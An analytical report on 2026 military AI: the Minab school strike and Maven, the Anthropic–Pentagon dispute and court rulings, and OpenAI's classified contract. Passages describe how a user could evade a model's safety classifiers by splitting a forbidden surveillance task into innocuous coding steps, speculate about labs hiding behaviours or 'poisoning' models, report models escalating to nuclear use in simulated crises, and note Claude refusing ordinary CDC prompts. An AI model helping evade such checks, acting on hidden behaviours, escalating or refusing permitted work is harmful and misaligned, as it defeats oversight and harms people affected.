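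AI's role is less clear. In March Just Security wrote that investigators were considering an AI-assisted targeting system as a possible source of the error, though officials had called that unlikely. Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, repeated Bloomberg's findings but left the other three causes out of its headline.

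The two accounts are compatible. The wrong label was years old, so it need not have come from a model. AI could still have contributed if staff trusted the system to do checks that analysts used to do by hand, or if the pace it allowed left no time to look at a recent picture of the building. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon has not released them, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the review puts on each cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in July that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame.

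Claude was part of Maven on the day of the strike, but no public evidence connects it to this target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said any such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

Amodei's reading of the limits seems correct, since they covered domestic surveillance and weapons that act without a human decision, and officers chose the coordinates at Minab. But the limits had little to do with the most common way a targeting system kills the wrong people, which is that a person approves a strike based on bad information. Anthropic would also have struggled to enforce a stricter rule, because months later it still did not know what its model had been used for.

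Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the military "clearly did not" take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The law of war requires armed forces to take these precautions whatever software they use.

### Speed, accuracy and over-reliance

Supporters of Maven argue that speed matters because targets move. If approving a strike takes a day, a missile launcher may have fired and left, and the strike may hit whoever has since moved into the yard where it stood. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. A system that collects the data could give them far more time to check who is in a building.

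The best-known evidence that Maven raises productivity comes from exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. The exercise figures cover only output, and only under practice conditions. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

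The saved hours can go into checking each target more thoroughly or into striking more targets. A tenfold rise in the number of strikes suggests that in Iran much of the time went into striking more. Errors then add up even if the system is no less accurate than before. If 1% of targets were wrong, 1,000 strikes would include ten mistakes and 13,000 strikes would include 130. (The 1% is only an illustration, since the Pentagon has not published the real rate.)

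The published accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024 and cover only image recognition. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. The models may have improved in the two years since. At those rates, though, having an analyst confirm each label is essential, because a commander who skips that step to save time relies on the less accurate identifications.

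Better evidence would come from comparing civilian deaths with and without the system. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) attempted a similar comparison for Maven's early use in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This undercuts the claim that AI targeting is bound to spare civilians. It does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have raised the toll by itself. The strikes Shabibi examined also predate Maven's use of language models.

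In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated crisis games against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

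Payne's models were playing heads of state, with no advisers and nothing at stake, and offering players a series of escalating options may encourage them to escalate. Maven's language model has a much smaller job, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how it would treat a launcher in a warehouse yard. The effect of deadlines is more worrying for military planners. If a time limit in the instructions can change a model's advice that much, staff who ask for courses of action under time pressure may get more aggressive suggestions than they would without it, and they would have no obvious way to notice.

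The best models' scores in the test by Johns and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the rules is a smaller problem. But a model with a perfect score could still have approved the Minab strike, because the database listed the building as part of a naval base, which is a lawful target.

Human approval did not prevent the error at Minab because the officers saw the same wrong label as the software. A reviewer can catch that kind of error only with a separate source of information, such as a fresh satellite image or the analyst's note from 2019, and enough time to look at it. Human Rights Watch wants militaries not to base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations, and the Pentagon can reply that people already make the final decision, but neither position fully addresses this problem.

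Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, because language models are good at searching scattered records, and one with access to the right tool might have found the 2019 note in seconds. A false warning that a base may be a school takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas mistaking a school for a base when proposing targets can get children killed. The main danger in using AI as a checker is that staff will treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to hit. Warnings also help only if officers are not allowed to skip them, as the alerts in the target-development platform illustrate.

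## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over limits on use

In the first week of the Iran war, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from all its systems, including Maven, which was helping them plan strikes. The reason was a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept any limits beyond those set by law.

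The most complete public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviews the emails, meetings and memos that the two sides presented.

### Two limits and a clause

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was much looser than its policy for the public. Lin noted that the Pentagon policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

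Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, gives prompts a risk score, but the scoring tool can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or what the military asks the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

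Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits on different grounds in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address". US agencies can, for example, buy commercial records of where people's phones have been. Analysts would need years to go through such records for a whole city, but a model might turn them into a profile of every resident in days. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. On weapons, he said Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

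A promise to obey the law would not have settled either point. Buying phone records can be legal, and the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is its own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Congress.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The order appeared in his memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had asked Anthropic for the same thing months earlier, but the memorandum probably made a compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now contradict a written order from the secretary.

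### The February deadline

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. The tone stayed respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

The argument was sharper in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". News reports in February about Claude's role in the Venezuela operation added to the tension.

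Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the Act would treat Claude as essential despite the alleged danger.

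Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology at once. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

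Taken literally, Hegseth's order covered far more than military software. Amazon, for instance, sells cloud services to the Pentagon and offers Claude to ordinary businesses, so it would have had to stop doing one or the other. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this part of the order.

Civilian agencies obeyed the president within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons production sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

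### The case for the designation

The written justification came after the announcement. Michael dated his four-page memo Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. The company had already sued by the time it received the determination itself, on 19 March according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

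On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown over the course of the negotiations, and he gave several reasons:

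- Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.
- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued.
- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation, in a conversation with a software vendor.

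The request for a phone call is the most serious of these, because an officer with minutes to act can't wait for a company to approve even a sensible exception. The conversation with the vendor is weaker evidence, because Michael did not say what the executive had asked or claim that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

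Michael's conduct also makes the memo harder to believe. On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Financial Times report, published the same day, that the two sides had reopened talks.

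### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The first law is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. Congress wrote it because the Pentagon's computer suppliers had become global and officials feared that someone would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding forces. The secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this risk from those systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. He cannot use Section 3252 to stop other agencies from buying the supplier's products or defence contractors from using them for unrelated work.

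The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader than Section 3252. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and it covers information technology more generally. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the government could use the Act to exclude a company from potentially all federal contracts. Hegseth's determination covered only the Pentagon's own purchases, including what contractors supply to it. Before 2026 there was only one publicly reported use of either law.

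Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that anyone excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 has no such route, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

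| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reference | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the designation barred | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's covered technology purchases |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
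| Interim decision | Judge blocked it on 26 March | Judges left it in force on 8 April |
| Main decision | Judge struck it down on 27 August | Judges upheld it, 2-1, on 25 September |

The interim decisions largely determined what happened over the next six months. Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

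Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They had not yet decided whether the designation was legal, but it stayed in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

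### August: the ruling against the Pentagon

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The government said that Anthropic had only refused to accept contract terms, which involved no speech, and that it would have responded the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence.

Lin rejected this mainly because of how officials had behaved. Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and the July 2025 contract. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael, in his memo, counted the company's dealings with the press as part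 of the risk.

She also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it before giving it notice of the evidence or a chance to reply. A reply could have corrected the memo's central claim, which was wrong. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor and afterwards cannot see it, change it or turn it off. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it.

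The government produced no evidence against this account and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later model before delivering it, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other company's opaque model, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

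Lin held that Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that argues openly about its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic while he was still negotiating with the company.

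Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said repeatedly that the Pentagon could choose whatever AI supplier it liked. But the government's position at the hearing seems to have troubled her. Her order recounts that a government lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covered the hearing on 30 July.

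Lin's findings on access and procedure rest on firm evidence, much of it uncontested. Motive is harder to establish, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon at about the same time, and a judge has to infer which of the two provoked the punishment. Hegseth's language supports her inference that it was the criticism. In the government's favour, Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years without any such reaction, and the punishment came only when he refused to sign.

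### September: the ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In his view, balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and Hegseth had stayed within his powers under the Act and the Constitution.

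The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, not from its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The majority thus disagreed directly with Lin over largely the same events.

At the hearing in May, Katsas had responded to the point that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it has delivered it. He said the Pentagon will soon need a new model because AI will be "totally different" within three months. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he and Rao also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque.

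That is a good answer to the argument about access. A military that keeps an old model to avoid a risky update falls behind, so every few months it has to rely on the lab's good faith. Testing reduces the danger but cannot remove it, because a hidden behaviour might appear only in a situation the testers did not try. However, the same is true of every closed model the Pentagon buys. To single out Anthropic, the government needs a reason to think the company is more likely than its rivals to tamper with a model.

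A model can also be "overly constrained" without sabotage, because ordinary safety training can lead it to refuse a request in the middle of an operation even if no one at the lab intended that. The only public example in the record is from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the test by FitzGerald and colleagues, Anthropic's public model refused less than half as many of the soldiers' questions as OpenAI's did, which gives little reason to single out Anthropic as a security risk over unexpected refusals.

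Henderson objected that Anthropic did not fit the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Clearinghouse summary states that she thought it did, but a "not" is almost certainly missing.) At the May hearing she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

The judges were therefore divided over what kind of conduct the 2018 Act covers. Hegseth had a reasonable case if it covers any supplier whose choices could disrupt a military system, but almost none if it covers only people who tamper with products in bad faith. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The phrase "any person" helps the Pentagon because it removes the need to call an American company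 an adversary, but it does not by itself turn an open disagreement over contract terms into sabotage.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc (before all the court's active judges). It argued that the ruling would let the government punish US companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

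The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Removal from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon finished the removal at about the time it had planned. By early October it was saying it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and had taken them out of Maven. A rehearing could remove the designation and make it easier for Anthropic to compete for new work, but it would not put Claude back into use at the Pentagon, and no court has suggested that the Pentagon must buy it.

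Civilian agencies were free to work with Anthropic again from late March, because Lin's injunction had suspended the president's order. According to April news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the others were removing theirs. Lin treated these contacts as further evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its products. Officials may instead have seen a risk and accepted it because they wanted the model's help with cyber defence.

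Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it about the designation. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. But that growth came after Lin's injunction, so it does not show how revenue would have changed if the measures had taken full effect.

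### Who should set the limits

For the Pentagon, the main issue is democratic control. Nobody elects Anthropic's executives, and a private company that can forbid a lawful use of its product gains some power over national defence without answering to the public for the results. Another supplier with different principles might refuse, say, to help defend a particular ally.

Limits on use are also hard to apply in practice because terms such as "mass surveillance" are imprecise. An officer may not know whether a search through thousands of phone records counts, and under a lab's usage policy it is not obvious that the officer's own lawyers have the final say. Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts may review national security decisions but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational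 uncertainty" created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic first answers that a company is free to refuse a deal, and that declining to sell a service on certain terms does not mean it has seized control of the military, which can buy the service elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. At the appeals hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that he contrasted this option with the supply-risk label, which is usually reserved for companies from countries that the United States sees as adversaries.

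Anthropic had also tested Claude and concluded that it was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. An aircraft maker should warn the military if a wing will fail above a certain speed, and few people would call that interference in military affairs. Anthropic went further by seeking a contract that would forbid the military from using Claude for this purpose, whereas an air force may still decide to exceed the safe speed in an emergency.

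The limit on autonomous weapons depends on the model's reliability, which tests can check, so the limit could be temporary. If a later Claude passed those tests, the reliability argument would no longer apply, and Anthropic would have to say whether it had another objection. A contract could have tied the limit to an agreed test rather than to Anthropic's judgement, which would also have removed the need for a phone call during an operation.

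The surveillance limit depends on a view about what the law should be. Amodei may well be right that Congress did not foresee what AI can do with commercial data, but in a democracy it is mainly up to Congress to fix that. Until it does, an "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use AI in ways that are legal only because of gaps in the law, and a supplier that considers those uses dangerous can avoid supporting them only by refusing the clause.

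The Pentagon's arguments about democratic control and unclear terms are good reasons to end the contract but much weaker reasons for the designation, which needs some evidence that Anthropic might tamper with its models. The government's best practical argument was that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of software from integrators such as Palantir. Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and the Pentagon could have dealt with much of it by adding a ban on Claude to those companies' contracts.

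## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the classified-network deals that followed

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, reproduces the agreement's main clauses. The company says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

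### The clauses

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. In the February text, each of the limits that follow is narrower than the red line it is supposed to enforce.

The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not cover a weapon if no rule requires human control of it. The limit on automated decisions has the same gap. For example, it would stop a command from using the model to decide which contractors' employees lose access to a base only if an existing rule required a person to approve that decision.

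The February wording on surveillance also relies on existing law. Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, several statutes and orders, and Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", so it would seem to allow monitoring under almost any constraint.

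On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added stricter language to their agreement, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the only published limit that clearly forbids something the law may allow.

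OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept in March that he did not believe the contract contained this exclusion, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. The exclusion is not in the wording OpenAI published, so he may be right about the contract, but the Pentagon could have given the assurance separately.

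A future administration could loosen the laws and policies that these clauses depend on. OpenAI says its limits would not change, because the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but only in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance statutes are cited with only the years in their titles, and lawyers normally read such citations as including later amendments. An unpublished clause may settle the point.

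### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The weapons limit therefore depends on whether Pentagon policy requires a human decision before each attack, which it does not. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

People can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. A commander might decide that a stretch of sea contains only enemy vessels, then release a weapon that picks its own targets there for an hour. The directive sets no fixed minimum level of human judgment that would rule this out. All autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous testing, and some need approval from senior officials, but the Pentagon may field those that meet these requirements.

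The key phrase dates from 2012, and the Pentagon kept it when it revised the directive in January 2023. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023), in an annotated copy of the directive, described the phrase as a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

Flexible wording makes military sense. A ship's automatic guns may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a rule that a person must approve each shot could get the crew killed. But the flexibility weakens OpenAI's clause, because if policy lets a weapon choose its own targets, the clause does not prevent an OpenAI model from directing it.

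The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and mines, so it does not cover an AI system that carries out a cyberattack or an unarmed drone that finds targets for other weapons to hit. It binds only the Pentagon, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

The testing requirement may be a bigger obstacle for language models. OpenAI's contract repeats the requirement that AI used in these weapons be tested to show that it performs as intended in realistic environments. That is hard to show for a model whose answers can change with small differences in the wording of a prompt.

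### Cloud, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI says it will back up the contract's terms by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safeguards and involving its own security-cleared staff.

Cloud-only deployment keeps the models off "edge devices", the computers on board a drone, vehicle or missile, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use an OpenAI model to pick a target. A weapon with a working data link, however, can take instructions from a distant data centre. OpenAI's argument that its contract could not permit fully autonomous weapons, because they "would require edge deployment", is therefore too strong. Delays and jamming make remote instructions a poor way to fight another aircraft, but they matter less for a slow drone watching a road. Cloud-only deployment also does not stop a model from ranking targets for an officer to approve, which OpenAI's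 limits allow.

The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that it can run and update itself. A classifier can block an explicit request, such as one for a dossier on a named journalist in Ohio, before the model answers. But it processes only the text that reaches it, so it can't check whether a judge signed a warrant or what the user does with the answer. A user can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless.

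OpenAI's cleared engineers will work alongside the military, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company has not explained which logs they can read or whether they can stop a job. They can hardly approve requests one by one, because Maven alone handles nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. If they can see the logs, they might notice a suspicious pattern over several weeks. But a clearance does not entitle anyone to see every programme, because the agency also decides who needs to know. Staff who did find a violation could not take classified details to the press.

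OpenAI's terms make it harder to argue that a lab's technical access was the Pentagon's main concern about Anthropic. Emil Michael's memo called Claude a security risk partly because Anthropic might change or disable it during an operation, which Judge Lin later found it had no way to do. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards around its own model and can update them while the model is in service. The Pentagon accepted this on the day it announced Anthropic's designation. Officials may control when OpenAI's updates take effect, or they may have trusted OpenAI more.

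OpenAI also says it is not supplying models with "guardrails off". The contract update it signed on 27 February has a section on refining "OpenAI Mission Models". An earlier document used the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" under that heading. Biddle reports that the government blacked out all the text in the update's section, so outsiders can't check how far the military models differ from the public ones.

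### A test case: location data on Americans

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records to anyone who pays, including government agencies. Suppose an Army intelligence office buys a year of records for an American city and asks the model to find everyone who attended protests outside a nearby base and work out where they live. The records contain device numbers instead of names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to match to its owner.

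Most of the laws cited in the contract would not clearly stop the request.

| Law or order | What it mainly does | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Bars unreasonable searches; police usually need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company | Disputed, because agencies argue that buying data on the open market is not a search |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Requires court approval for many wiretaps and similar surveillance | Probably none, because the office intercepts nothing |
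| National Security Act, 1947 | Organises the intelligence agencies and their oversight | No general ban on buying data |
| Executive Order 12333, 1981 | Sets rules for collecting and keeping information about Americans | Requires an approved purpose and procedures |
| Posse Comitatus Act, 1878 | Restricts the military's role in law enforcement | Could apply if the office is helping the police make arrests |

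Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the government can currently buy such data and feed it to AI systems, which they said would in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

The February clauses would have added little. The office would have had to state a foreign intelligence purpose, such as finding out whether foreign agents had joined the protests. It could also have argued that a search limited to one city and one year was not "unconstrained".

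The March wording is much harder to get around. Working out where protesters live is deliberate tracking, and the amendment expressly covers bought data, so on a plain reading the contract forbids the request. The office might reply that it was looking for foreign agents and that any surveillance of Americans was unintentional. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveats about "intentional" surveillance were worryingly unclear. Lawyers might also argue that the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. That argument is weaker, because the reference to bought data would then have almost no effect.

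The promise about intelligence agencies might not apply either, since an Army office is not obviously an agency "like the NSA". If the FBI or an immigration agency made the request, the Pentagon's contract would not apply, and the answer would depend on that agency's own terms.

OpenAI's classifiers might flag the request if the office typed it in full. But the office could ask for a program that groups location points by where each phone spends the night, then run it on its own computers. That would look like ordinary coding work, and the records would never reach the model, so OpenAI's staff would have little reason to notice.

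OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it did find out. The protesters probably couldn't enforce a contract they had not signed, even if they learned of the search. The March amendment is therefore the only clear barrier in this example, and it works only if the office obeys it or OpenAI detects the breach.

Biddle argues that the deal allows any use the government deems legal. Judging by the published text, this is close to right for weapons and automated decisions, but too broad for surveillance because of the March amendment. OpenAI replies that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. However, an agency may regard analysing bought data as lawful and may not call it surveillance.

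Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has a different objection to company guardrails. She told Biddle that private corporations should not make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". The Pentagon makes a similar argument for "all lawful uses", but Khlaaf also fears that "minimal refusal" means few or no safeguards.

### The eight-company agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks. The morning press release listed seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, so some early reports list only seven.

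The companies supply different things. SpaceX offers Grok, while OpenAI and Google have their own closed models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud infrastructure. NVIDIA makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models. Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs, focuses on open-weight models, which leave the developer with the least control. Michael described "open source" models as a new effort for the Pentagon.

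DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* quotes the condition common to the agreements, "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose start dates or payments, or tell DefenseScoop whether all eight companies had full authorisation to run on the classified networks.

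Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, called the expansion "long overdue". She said that much of the Pentagon's work consists of forms and briefing papers, and that users who can compare several models will learn more quickly that each behaves differently. She also said the Pentagon needs to train users to avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily.

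### Google's terms

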